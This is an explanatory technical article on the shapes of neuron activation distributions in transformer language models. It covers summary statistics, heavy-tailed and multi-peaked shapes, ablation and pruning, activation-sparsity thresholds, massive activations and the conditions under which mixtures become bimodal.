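# Non-Gaussian and multi-peaked neuron activations in transformers, and what they mean for interpretability and pruning

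## Neuron activations and the numbers that summarise them

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, arranged in vectors. A neuron is one position in one of these vectors, and its activation is the number at that position for a given token. The activation changes from token to token, and a histogram of its values over a large body of text shows the neuron's activation distribution.

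Researchers use these distributions mainly in interpretability (working out how a trained network arrives at its outputs), to find which neurons respond to which kinds of input, and in pruning, to find which neurons can be removed. Models have too many neurons for anyone to inspect every histogram, so researchers often summarise each neuron's activations by their mean and standard deviation. Those two numbers completely describe a Gaussian (the bell curve), but many neurons' activations have some other shape: a sharp spike at zero with long tails, two separate peaks, or a single peak away from zero.

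### Where the neurons are

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block reads from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. Attention moves information between tokens, while the feed-forward block works on one token at a time. The neurons are inside the blocks, between the input and output maps.

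A plain feed-forward block takes the (normalised) stream vector $x$ and computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\, f(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron. The weighted sum it produces, plus a bias, is the neuron's pre-activation. The nonlinear function $f$ turns the pre-activation into the activation. The activation scales one column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which is a fixed vector, and the block adds the result to the stream. A block of this kind typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

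Three choices of $f$ are common. ReLU, $\max(0,u)$, sets every negative pre-activation to zero. GELU is $u\,\Phi(u)$, where $\Phi(u)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $u$, and SiLU is $u/(1+e^{-u})$. Both stay close to ReLU for large inputs but dip below zero for moderately negative ones, with minimums of about −0.17 for GELU and −0.28 for SiLU.

The nonlinear function can drastically change the shape of a distribution. If a pre-activation is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, ReLU makes the activation exactly zero on half of tokens. If the mean is −2 instead, that share rises to 98%. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pre-activations of most neurons in the models studied resemble a Gaussian on the usual statistics. The activations of the same neurons could still have a large spike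 at zero, so it matters whether a paper plots pre-activations or activations.

Newer models mostly use a gated block. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions and found that they predicted missing text slightly better than ReLU at equal size, though he offered no explanation for the gain. The version with SiLU, called SwiGLU, is now the common choice according to *Flash Multi-Head Feed-Forward Network* (2025):

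$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\right],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Each neuron now has two linear inputs, and its activation is a product. A large gate value times a negative "up" value gives a negative activation of any size, so the floor near zero is gone and the distribution can have long tails on both sides.

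An attention block has several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ for every token $j$, mixes these vectors into $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$ for the current token $i$, and adds $W_O z_i$ to the residual stream. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are non-negative and sum to 1, so $z_i$ is a weighted average of value vectors. Its coordinates are the attention pre-out neurons, which *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) studies. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a model with 52 layers, each with 19,968 SwiGLU units and 32 heads of 128 coordinates, for a total of about 1.04 million feed-forward neurons and 213,000 attention neurons.

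In the standard design, no nonlinear function acts on an attention pre-out neuron, so nothing makes zero or positive values special. The choice of axes is also partly arbitrary. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) points out that $W_V$ and $W_O$ amount to a single linear map. Multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse therefore changes the neurons and their histograms but not the head's output. *Dissecting Language Models* (Pochinkov and Schoots, 2024) reports that a change of this kind to Meta's OPT-1.3B left the model's loss on code at 1.878.

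In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that the shape of an activation distribution can depend heavily on the choice of axes. They looked across the coordinates of one token's residual stream vector, rather than at one coordinate over many tokens, and found values with far heavier tails than a Gaussian. After a random rotation, which preserves the information in the vector, the tails matched a Gaussian almost exactly.

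Some recent models add a gate to the standard attention design. Qiu and colleagues' gate multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, and they found that most of these numbers were close to zero. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model that applies such a gate to each coordinate separately in 27 of its 32 layers, and Muse Glimmer uses gated attention throughout. Gates of this kind would probably produce more values near zero, but Pochinkov and various coauthors measured attention neurons only in models without them.

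### From tokens to summary statistics

To obtain an activation distribution, researchers run a model over a dataset and record a neuron's activation at each token. The distribution depends on both the neuron and the dataset, since the same neuron may behave differently on English prose and on computer code. Sample sizes vary widely. Gurnee and colleagues used 100 million tokens, while Pochinkov and Schoots used about 100,000.

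Storing every value is expensive. For the feed-forward neurons of a model the size of Muse Glimmer, 100,000 tokens would fill about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per value. Pochinkov and Schoots instead updated their statistics as the tokens went by and threw the activations away. Running totals of $x$, $x^2$ and $|x|$ are enough for the four most common statistics. With $x_1,\dots,x_N$ for the activations on $N$ tokens, these are

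$$\text{mean } \mu=\frac1N\sum_t x_t,\qquad \text{standard deviation } s=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_t (x_t-\mu)^2},$$

$$\text{root mean square}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_t x_t^2},\qquad \text{mean absolute value}=\frac1N\sum_t |x_t|.$$

The standard deviation measures spread around the mean, whereas the root mean square and the mean absolute value measure distance from zero. The square of the root mean square equals $\mu^2+s^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $s$ is the standard deviation. A neuron that has an activation of 5 on every token therefore has a root mean square of 5 and a standard deviation of 0, so whether it counts as active depends on which of the two we use.

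Two further statistics, skewness and kurtosis, describe the distribution's shape. Skewness is the average cube of the standardised value $(x_t-\mu)/s$. It is positive when the longer tail lies on the right and zero for any symmetric distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same value. Extreme values contribute heavily to this average, while all the tokens within one standard deviation of the mean together contribute at most 1. Kurtosis is therefore mainly a measure of tails, although authors often describe it as a measure of peakedness as well.

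A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3 under the definition used in *CRANE* (2026), a method for finding language-specific neurons. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a Gaussian scores zero. If the convention isn't stated, a "kurtosis of 3" can therefore mean either a Gaussian or something as heavy-tailed as a double exponential. Kurtosis is also used as a proxy for selectivity, because a neuron tuned to one rare feature should stay near its usual value most of the time and occasionally jump far away. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) applies it to pre-activations in this way for both language and vision models.

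The peak, or mode, is the value around which activations are most frequent, and it cannot be computed from running totals. Pochinkov and colleagues sort the activations into bins of equal width and take the midpoint of the fullest bin. The result depends somewhat on the bin width, and if a neuron has two peaks of similar height, a small change in the data can move the estimated mode from one peak to the other. Histograms need little memory even for large models, since 200 bins for each of a million neurons take up less than a gigabyte. But one has to choose the range of the bins before seeing the data, or make a second pass.

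### Three neurons with the same mean and standard deviation

The density of a Gaussian is

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2s^2},$$

and $\mu$ and $s$ are the only free quantities in it. Anyone who knows them can work out everything else, from the skewness to the share of tokens above any threshold. For a distribution of unknown shape the same two numbers give only a location and a scale. They do imply some limits. Whatever the shape, at most one token in nine lies three or more standard deviations from the mean. For a Gaussian the true figure is about one in 370, and the gap between the two leaves a lot of room.

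Three neurons can all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 but different activation distributions. The first is Gaussian. The second follows a double-exponential (Laplace) distribution, whose density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|x|/b}$ has a sharp peak at zero. Its variance is $2b^2$, so a standard deviation of 1 requires $b \approx 0.707$. The third neuron's activation is always +1 or −1, with equal probability.

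| | Gaussian | Double-exponential | Always +1 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Share of tokens beyond 3 (either sign) | 0.27% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Share of tokens within 0.1 of zero | 8% | 13% | 0 |

All three neurons have a root mean square of 1 and a skewness of 0, so those two statistics would not distinguish them either. The double-exponential neuron spends more time near zero than the Gaussian one and also produces more extreme values. Over 100,000 tokens it passes ±5 about 85 times, while the Gaussian neuron most likely never would. If the rare large values carry the information, a researcher who sees only the standard deviation has little reason to suspect that they exist. The third neuron never takes its mean value. All the information lies in which of its two values it takes, and a researcher with only the mean and standard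 deviation would have no reason to suspect that there are just two.

Kurtosis separates these three neurons, but distributions with different shapes can have the same kurtosis. A neuron whose activation is 0 on two thirds of tokens, +1.73 on one sixth and −1.73 on one sixth has three peaks, yet its mean (0), standard deviation (1), skewness (0) and kurtosis (3) match those of a standard Gaussian. The Gaussian-like figures that Gurnee and colleagues report for most neurons are good evidence against long tails, but weaker evidence that the histograms look like bell curves.

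Cruder summaries have a similar problem. Several methods for finding neurons tied to a particular language record only how often each neuron is positive on text in that language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a neuron can be positive almost equally often on two languages while its activations on them fall in clearly separate ranges. For example, a neuron with activations near 1 on French and near 3 on German would get the same score for both, since it is positive on every token.

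### Ablation and pruning

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a value that doesn't depend on the current input, and then measuring how much worse the model performs. The replacement may be zero, the neuron's mean, its peak, or its value on an unrelated input. Pochinkov and colleagues expect ablation to hurt performance in two ways. The model loses whatever information the neuron provided, and a replacement far from the neuron's usual value also pushes the residual stream into states that later layers rarely receive. Only the second effect depends on the replacement value. For the neuron that is always at +1 or −1, the mean is zero, so zero ablation and mean ablation both insert a value that the neuron never takes.

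Pruning removes parts of a model permanently. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or whole attention heads. For a plain feed-forward neuron, this means deleting its input weights, its bias and its output weights. For an attention pre-out neuron, it means deleting one row of $W_V$, the matching bias entry and one column of $W_O$. Deleting a neuron has the same effect as ablating it to zero on every token. A researcher who prefers another constant can add that constant times the deleted output weights to the block's output bias. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero where they seem dispensable, and leaves every neuron in place with fewer inputs. Most pruning research aims to make models smaller or cheaper to run, but Pochinkov and Schoots removed neurons to find out whether one could delete a skill such as programming from a model and keep its other skills.

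The question about shapes came up in that project, which Nicky Pochinkov described in a 2023 post on separating coding from the other abilities of language models. Pochinkov tried to prune two families of Meta models, OPT and Galactica, by comparing each neuron's activity on code with its activity on general text. For feed-forward neurons, Pochinkov counted how often the activation was positive. Attention neurons have no nonlinear function to make a positive value meaningful, so Pochinkov plotted histograms for some of them to find a different statistic. Most were very non-Gaussian. The majority looked like double exponentials around zero, others like Gaussians around some other value or like something in between, and a small number seemed to have several peaks. The pruning code kept only running summaries, such as the mean and standard deviation, so every neuron had to be ranked from those.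 Despite the shapes in the plots, Pochinkov first tried the standard deviation because it is the usual measure of spread, and asked readers to suggest something better.

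## Activations peaked at zero with long tails

Several distributions have a peak at zero and long tails, including the double exponential, which most of Pochinkov's attention neurons resembled. These distributions differ in how many activations are small enough to ignore and in how often very large ones occur.

### Telling the shapes apart

The easiest way to compare tails is to plot the logarithm of the density. A Gaussian then becomes a parabola, which falls faster and faster away from the centre. A double exponential becomes a tent, with two straight sides that meet in a point at zero. The logistic distribution, with density

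$$p(x)=\frac{e^{-x/c}}{c\,(1+e^{-x/c})^2},$$

is a tent with a rounded top. It resembles a Gaussian near zero and falls off like a double exponential further out.

Student's t distribution has heavier tails than any of these. Its density is proportional to $(1+x^2/\nu)^{-(\nu+1)/2}$, where $\nu$ is called the degrees of freedom. The density falls as a power of $x$ rather than exponentially, so on the logarithmic plot the curve flattens as $x$ grows. Smaller values of $\nu$ give heavier tails. The kurtosis is infinite for $\nu$ between 2 and 4, and the variance is also infinite when $\nu$ is 2 or less.

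The table compares the four shapes at mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| | Gaussian | Logistic | Double-exponential | Student's t, $\nu=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 3 | 4.2 | 6 | infinite |
| Half of all values lie within | ±0.67 | ±0.61 | ±0.49 | ±0.44 |
| Share beyond ±3 | 0.27% | 0.86% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Share beyond ±10 | practically none | 1 in 38 million | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 2,400 |

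The last two columns agree at three standard deviations but differ by a factor of almost 600 at ten. A sample of 100,000 tokens would contain about 42 values beyond ten standard deviations under the t distribution and most likely none under the double exponential. Any finite sample has finite kurtosis, so the t distribution's infinite kurtosis never appears in real data. Instead, the measured kurtosis tends to keep growing as one adds tokens, which is a useful warning sign.

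A ReLU neuron has a different kind of peak, because a fixed share of its activations are exactly zero. Halving the width of a histogram's central bin roughly halves the share of tokens in it if the activations follow a double exponential. For a ReLU neuron, the bin that contains zero always includes every token on which the neuron is off, however narrow the bin is.

### What researchers measured

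In 2023, researchers at Conjecture plotted histograms of residual stream values in GPT-2 and described them as nearly Gaussian with a few extreme outliers. One reader found that exponential decay fitted the published curves well and that a Gaussian did not. Another reported from unpublished work that the tails of activations usually fall off somewhere between $e^{-x^2}$ and $e^{-x}$, closer to the latter, and recommended the logistic distribution.

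Levinson followed this up in 2024 by fitting several distributions to the residual streams of three GPT-2 models and three of EleutherAI's Pythia models. The text covered ten subjects in twelve styles, with 200 sentences for each combination. For each layer and combination, Levinson pooled all the values and looked for the distribution that fitted them best. In Pythia, the logistic distribution and its close relatives fitted best in 85% of cases, and a t distribution with between 2 and 3.7 degrees of freedom did in another 7.4%. GPT-2 had heavier tails, and t distributions with few degrees of freedom fitted best in 37% of cases. Levinson also saw small side peaks in many of the histograms.

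These percentages count against a pure double exponential for the pooled residual stream. The candidates included the generalised normal family, which has the Gaussian and the double exponential as special cases, but that family and one other together fitted best in only 4.7% of Pythia cases. The percentages don't measure how good the fits were, because a best fit is only the best of the candidates.

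In *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, Liu, Ponnusamy and colleagues (2024) ran Meta's Llama-3-8B on web text and plotted four vectors in several layers: the inputs to the attention and feed-forward blocks, and the intermediate vectors within those blocks. The inputs looked Gaussian, and the intermediate vectors looked like double exponentials. The intermediate vector in an attention block consists of the attention pre-out neurons, so the result agrees with what Pochinkov saw in OPT. Both comparisons were visual, however, and a logistic distribution might have fitted just as well.

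Feed-forward pre-activations, the values that enter the nonlinear function, seem to be closer to Gaussian. Gurnee and colleagues found this for most neurons in the GPT-2-style models they studied. In *Spark Transformer* (2025), You, Wu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Google model with a modified feed-forward block. Its pre-activations were Gaussian at the start of training, as expected with random weights, and still approximately Gaussian at the end.

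These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the network and their histograms group the data differently. Pochinkov, and Gurnee and colleagues, looked at each neuron separately over many tokens, whereas the Conjecture researchers, Levinson, and Liu and colleagues pooled many coordinates into one histogram.

Pooling can create long tails by itself. Suppose that neuron $k$ is exactly Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_k^2$. The pooled histogram is then a mixture of Gaussians, and its kurtosis is

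$$3\,\frac{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma_k^4)}{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma_k^2)^2}=3\left(1+\frac{\operatorname{var}(\sigma_k^2)}{\operatorname{mean}(\sigma_k^2)^2}\right).$$

If Gaussian neurons with the same mean are pooled, the pooled kurtosis is above 3 whenever their variances differ. If half the neurons have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half a standard deviation of 3, the pooled kurtosis is 4.9, higher than that of a logistic distribution, even though no neuron in the pool has long tails.

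A pooled Gaussian can be misleading too. If each neuron had a constant activation and those constants followed a bell curve, the pooled histogram would look Gaussian even though no neuron's activation ever changed. Levinson's fits therefore describe the residual stream as a whole and don't establish how a typical coordinate is distributed. They are also weak evidence about how the model works, because pooling coordinates with different scales could produce non-Gaussian curves even if each coordinate were a sum of many small independent contributions. One reader of the Conjecture post had argued that such curves count against the idea that a language model is a collection of many small independent heuristics, because the sum of their contributions should be Gaussian.

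### Why a neuron might or might not be Gaussian

The central limit theorem gives a reason to expect Gaussian pre-activations. A pre-activation is a weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of residual stream coordinates. A sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian, even if the terms themselves aren't, provided that no small group of them supplies most of the variance. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah randomly rotated the residual stream, each new coordinate was a weighted sum of all the old ones, and the heavy tails disappeared.

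In a trained transformer, these conditions only partly hold. The stream coordinates aren't independent, since a change of topic or language can shift many of them together, and a few coordinates may be far larger than the rest. Training also sets the weights, and if a neuron's weights line up with one rare feature of the text, its pre-activation will be large when the feature is present and small otherwise, no matter how many terms are in the sum. The theorem doesn't apply to a gated neuron's activation, because that activation is a product.

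The spread may also change from token to token, and this can turn a Gaussian into exactly a double exponential. Suppose that a neuron's activation on each token is Gaussian with mean 0, but with a variance $V$ that depends on the token. To find the overall distribution we can use its characteristic function, the average of $e^{itx}$, which identifies a distribution uniquely. For a Gaussian with variance $V$ it equals $e^{-Vt^2/2}$. If $V$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $2b^2$, averaging over $V$ gives

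$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{2b^2}\,e^{-V/2b^2}\,e^{-Vt^2/2}\,dV=\frac{1}{1+b^2t^2},$$

which is the characteristic function of a double exponential with scale $b$. Tokens with a small variance produce the sharp peak, and tokens with a large variance produce the tails.

The logistic and Student's t distributions are also mixtures of zero-mean Gaussians, with different distributions for $V$. The kurtosis formula for pooled neurons also applies here, with tokens in place of neurons. The standard deviation of $V$ equals its mean for a double exponential and is about 63% of its mean for a logistic distribution.

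An attention neuron's variance can change with how widely its head spreads its attention, because the neuron is a weighted average of value-vector coordinates from different tokens. If those coordinates were independent with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, the variance of the average would be $s^2\sum_j A_{ij}^2$, where $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights. The standard deviation would be $s$ when the head attends to a single token and $s/10$ when it spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens. A head that alternates between the two would give its neurons a sharp peak and long tails. To test this explanation, one could group tokens by $\sum_j A_{ij}^2$ and plot a histogram for each group. If changing variance is the main cause, these histograms should look much more Gaussian than the combined one.

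Another possible explanation, which Liu and colleagues mention, is that multiplying a random Gaussian matrix by an independent Gaussian vector gives a generalised Laplace distribution. They add that real weights and activations aren't independent. Even if they were, the result would be almost Gaussian at realistic sizes. For a vector with $n$ coordinates, the kurtosis of the result is $3(1+2/n)$. This is 6 for $n=2$, where the distribution is exactly double exponential, but only 3.001 for the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3-8B's stream.

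For gated feed-forward neurons, the multiplication probably explains this shape better. The product of two independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 has a kurtosis of 9. If one of them first passes through a ReLU, the kurtosis rises to 18 and half of the products are exactly zero. SiLU should have a similar effect. A gated neuron can therefore have a sharp peak and long tails even when both of its linear inputs are Gaussian. This would explain why Gurnee and colleagues found Gaussians before the nonlinear function while Liu and colleagues found something like a double exponential after it.

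### Skipping small activations

Activation sparsity uses this shape to make models run faster. When a model generates text for a single user, it spends most of the time loading weights from memory. If an activation is zero, the hardware doesn't need to load the column of weights that the activation multiplies. In ReLU models, about 95% of the feed-forward activations are zero. Newer models have few exact zeros, so researchers set small activations to zero, which introduces a small error. Unlike pruning, this removes no weights, and the set of skipped neurons changes with every token.

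Skipping half the activations requires a threshold equal to their median absolute value. At a standard deviation of 1, this threshold is 0.67 for a Gaussian and 0.49 for a double exponential. Using the Gaussian threshold on double-exponential activations would skip 61% of them instead of 50%. Using the double-exponential threshold on Gaussian activations would skip only 38%.

Skipping half the values also does less damage if the distribution is sharply peaked. The half of the values closest to zero contributes 7% of the sum of squares for a Gaussian, but only 3% for a double exponential. TEAL, the method of Liu and colleagues, searches for the sparsity levels that disturb each layer's output least. Within the feed-forward block, it skips the most activations at the final matrix, whose input looks double-exponential. When set to skip half of all activations in Llama-3-70B, TEAL removed 80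 to 90% of the inputs to the attention output matrix in the middle layers, and 50 to 60% in the first and last layers.

TEAL takes each threshold directly from a sample of activations on ordinary text, without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. Skipping 40% of activations raised the perplexity of Llama-3-8B (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 5.87 to 6.21. Skipping 50% raised it to 6.67, and skipping 65% raised it to 9.06. At 50%, text generation was 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, depending on the model and hardware.

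A single threshold for the whole model would work badly because the scale of activations varies so much between layers. *Activation Sparsity Opportunities for Compressing General Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 65% of the values from the gate matrix in Llama-3-8B's first layer are below 0.1 in magnitude. In Microsoft's Phi-3, a cutoff of 0.6 would remove about half of the values.

Some methods do rely on the Gaussian formula, because it takes little compute. Chong You and colleagues wanted to keep the top 8% of 13,824 feed-forward neurons on each token. Sorting the values would have slowed down training, so they computed the mean and standard deviation across the neurons and set the threshold 1.41 standard deviations above the mean, a level that 8% of a Gaussian exceeds. The share of neurons kept stayed close to 8% throughout training. Google's Gemma 3n seems to use the same idea.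 According to the Gemma documentation's *Gemma3n E4B*, the model has 95% activation sparsity in its first ten layers and none in the others. An unofficial technical page, pccx's *Gemma 3N*, gives the cutoff as the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations.

The success of this rule is weaker evidence that activations are Gaussian than it may seem. A double exponential with the same mean and standard deviation would have 6.9% of its values above the Gaussian cutoff for the top 8%, and 4.9% above the cutoff for the top 5%. The two densities cross in the tails, and the shape hardly matters near these cutoffs. It matters much more for a method that removes half the values or keeps only the top 0.1%.

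A threshold set from real data can miss its target because the distribution can change after calibration. In *TopK-Guided*, Agarwalla and Lin (2026) set TEAL to skip 50% of activations in Llama-2-7B, but it skipped between 47.6% and 48.4% on three datasets. The alternative is to keep a fixed number of the largest values for each token, as WINA does after weighting each value by the size of its weight column. This hits the target exactly, but it treats a token with many large activations the same as one with few. Agarwalla and Lin let the number vary from token to token by up to one percentage point, and skip fewer activations in the layers where skipping does the most harm. At 70% sparsity on Llama-3-8B, they reached a perplexity of 21.6, compared with 24.1 for TEAL and 27.8 for WINA. All three results are poor, since the model has a perplexity of around 9 on that dataset when no activations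 are skipped.

Skipping activations in one layer also changes the distribution in the next. *Prox* (2026) deals with this by setting thresholds one layer at a time, with the earlier layers already sparse.

A much larger shift occurs when a model serves several users at once, because they must all share one set of skipped neurons. Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* that TEAL lost 58 to 68 percentage points of accuracy on reasoning problems in this setting, at a target of 50%. Their own method accumulates importance scores over time and keeps a fixed number of top neurons. When they changed only the selection rule, keeping a fixed number of neurons preserved accuracy, while selecting them by a threshold did not.

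A threshold set for individual values can remove the wrong fraction once values from several users are combined. For example, a threshold of 0.67 on absolute value removes half of the values drawn from a standard Gaussian. If one averages the absolute values of four independent draws, only about 37% of the averages fall below the threshold. If one averages the signed values and then takes the absolute value, 82% do.

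Replacing small activations with zero also causes a systematic error if those activations are not centred on zero. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) corrects for this kind of error by adding a learned constant vector to the sparse activations. Because the vector doesn't depend on the input, one can fold it into the layer's bias without adding computation.

### Massive activations

The outliers that the Conjecture researchers saw in GPT-2 occurred in the same few coordinates across tokens and layers, rather than being just the far end of a smooth tail. Setting them to zero had a large effect on the model's loss. Researchers now call extreme values of this kind in the residual stream "massive activations".

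In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through several Llama and Qwen models. These activations occur in a few coordinates and on a few tokens, mainly the first token of a text and delimiters such as full stops and newlines. Position matters much more than the word. In all seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so later in the text. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the stream, where they stay through the middle layers until blocks near the end cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer.

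These early blocks are gated feed-forward blocks, and Sun and colleagues attribute the size of the values to the gate's multiplication. For the affected tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged, so the block multiplies two linear functions of its input and its output grows with the square of the input.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that this approximation for SiLU held in only one of six models. They argue that a single coordinate of the block's input triggers the massive activations. For the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 had a value of about 8.8, all the others stayed below 2 in magnitude, and the block's output reached values of around 400. To test this, they fed the block random vectors and moved the largest value to different positions. Of the positions they tried, only coordinate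 894 produced massive activations.

The two accounts describe SiLU's behavior differently, but in both the output grows roughly quadratically once the input is large enough. Mao and colleagues also show that, for such large inputs, nearly all of the output in LLaMA-3.2-1B comes from one of 8,192 feed-forward neurons. That neuron's activations must therefore include extreme outliers, mostly from the first tokens of texts.

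Attention neurons are less exposed to extreme values because the model normalises the stream before each attention block. This limits every coordinate to the square root of the stream's dimension (64 for a dimension of 4,096), before any learned rescaling. Sun and colleagues found that normalisation turns the affected tokens into nearly the same vector, whatever the word. Many heads direct most of their attention to these tokens, which are called attention sinks. The value vectors of sink tokens must also be nearly the same, so a head that attends almost only to a sink gives nearly the same output every time. If that output is small, this would be another source of the sharp peak at zero in attention neurons.

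The size of massive activations depends heavily on how a model is built and trained. Sun and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models, changing one thing at a time. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard model and 12,275 in one trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It was 520 in a model with an extra normalisation step at the end of each block, and 153 and 92 in two other variants. The three models with the smallest values predicted text at least as well as the standard one.

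Gates on attention also reduce the largest activations. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate halved the largest values without clearly reducing attention to the first token. It also cites an earlier experiment in which a gate cut the largest value from 1,053 to 125. Statistics that were badly distorted in Llama 2 may therefore be much less distorted in a newer design.

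### Measures of spread that resist extreme values

Even one massive activation can greatly inflate the standard deviation. Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over 1,000 tokens, and one value is replaced by 300. The mean rises to 0.3, the standard deviation to about 9.5, and the kurtosis from 3 to about 976, close to the maximum possible for 1,000 values. The Gaussian formula for a threshold that removes half the values would then give 6.4, which removes every value except the outlier. One extreme value per 1,000 tokens is a realistic rate, because Pochinkov's samples of 100,000 tokens came from about 100 texts, and massive activations often occur at the first token of a text.

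The mean absolute value is less sensitive to the outlier because it doesn't square it, and in this example it rises from 0.80 to 1.10. It is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the scale $b$ of a double exponential centred on zero, just as the root mean square is for the scale of a zero-mean Gaussian. Another option is to clip each activation before adding it to the running totals. Clipping at ±10 would keep the standard deviation at about 1.05, but it requires choosing the limit in advance.

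Quantiles are even more robust. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the values from their median, stays at about 0.67 in the example with or without the outlier. People often multiply it by 1.48 to estimate the standard deviation, but that factor is correct only for Gaussians. For a double exponential with standard deviation 1, the estimate would be 0.73. Like the mode, quantiles require either a histogram for each neuron or a stored sample of values. *Prox* keeps a random sample of up to 200,000 values for each threshold.

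Robust measures can also miss a neuron's most informative activations. If a ReLU neuron is off on more than half of tokens, its median and median absolute deviation are both zero, however strongly it responds to the rest. The same problem affects a neuron that responds only to a rare feature, because its informative activations count as outliers. It therefore seems better to leave first tokens, whose extreme values come mostly from their position, out of the statistics and to record a high percentile, such as the 99.9th, alongside the robust measure of spread. First tokens still matter to the model, however. Liu and colleagues found that skipping small activations on the initial tokens of a prompt did far more harm than skipping them on all the others.

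## Activations with two or more peaks

A bimodal distribution has two peaks with a dip between them, and a multimodal one has several. The peaks can differ in height and width. In the extreme case, a neuron takes only the values +1 and −1. In a real neuron, the activations spread around each value, and if they spread far enough, the dip disappears.

A few other shapes are easy to confuse with multiple peaks. A skewed distribution has a longer tail on one side, but the density keeps falling along that tail instead of rising again. A single peak away from zero has no dip, and subtracting a constant moves it to zero. Outliers are harder to tell from a small second peak, since both consist of a few values far from the rest. They form a peak only if they cluster. In models with massive activations, for example, the first tokens of 100 texts would add 100 nearly equal values to a feed-forward neuron's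 sample of 100,000. If those values lie far from the rest, they form a second peak containing 0.1% of the tokens.

### When two groups produce two peaks

Suppose that half of a neuron's activations come from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_1$ and half from one with mean $\mu_2$, and that both have standard deviation $s$. The combined distribution has two peaks if and only if

$$|\mu_1-\mu_2|>2s.$$

*Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) gives a short proof that an equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $s$ has two peaks exactly when their centres are more than $2s$ apart. A Gaussian density curves downward within one standard deviation of its centre and upward further out. By symmetry, the combined density is flat at the midpoint between the two centres. If the centres are more than $2s$ apart, the midpoint is more than one standard deviation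 from both, so both densities curve upward there and the midpoint is the bottom of a dip. If the centres are closer, both densities curve downward there and the midpoint is a peak. It is the only peak, because any other would have a mirror image, making three, and two Gaussians can't produce more than two.

In the survey data that Schilling and his coauthors used, the combined distribution of young men's and women's heights has a single peak, although textbooks often give the heights of men and women as an example of a bimodal distribution. The average heights of the two groups differed by 5.2 inches, and the standard deviations were just under 3 inches.

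The dip is shallow when the separation is slightly above the limit. At 2.2 standard deviations, the density at the midpoint is only 3% lower than at the peaks. The dip grows to 13% at 2.5 standard deviations and 36% at 3. A histogram bin with 1,000 tokens varies by about 3% by chance, and by more if neighbouring tokens have similar activations, so chance can hide a shallow dip. It can also create peaks, which is why statistical tests for extra peaks exist. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph of 175 students lined up by height, in which the heights look bimodal even though all the students were men.

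Groups of unequal size need a larger separation, because the tail of the larger group can hide the smaller one. The shape of the groups matters too. For an equal mixture of two double exponentials with scale $b$ and centres at $-c$ and $+c$, the density between the centres is

$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-c/b}\cosh(x/b),$$

which is lowest at the midpoint for every $c>0$. Two equal groups of this kind therefore always produce two peaks, however close they are. The table gives the separation at which a second peak appears, in standard deviations of one group.

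| Share of tokens in the smaller group | Gaussian groups | Double-exponential groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | any |
| 30% | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 3.2 |

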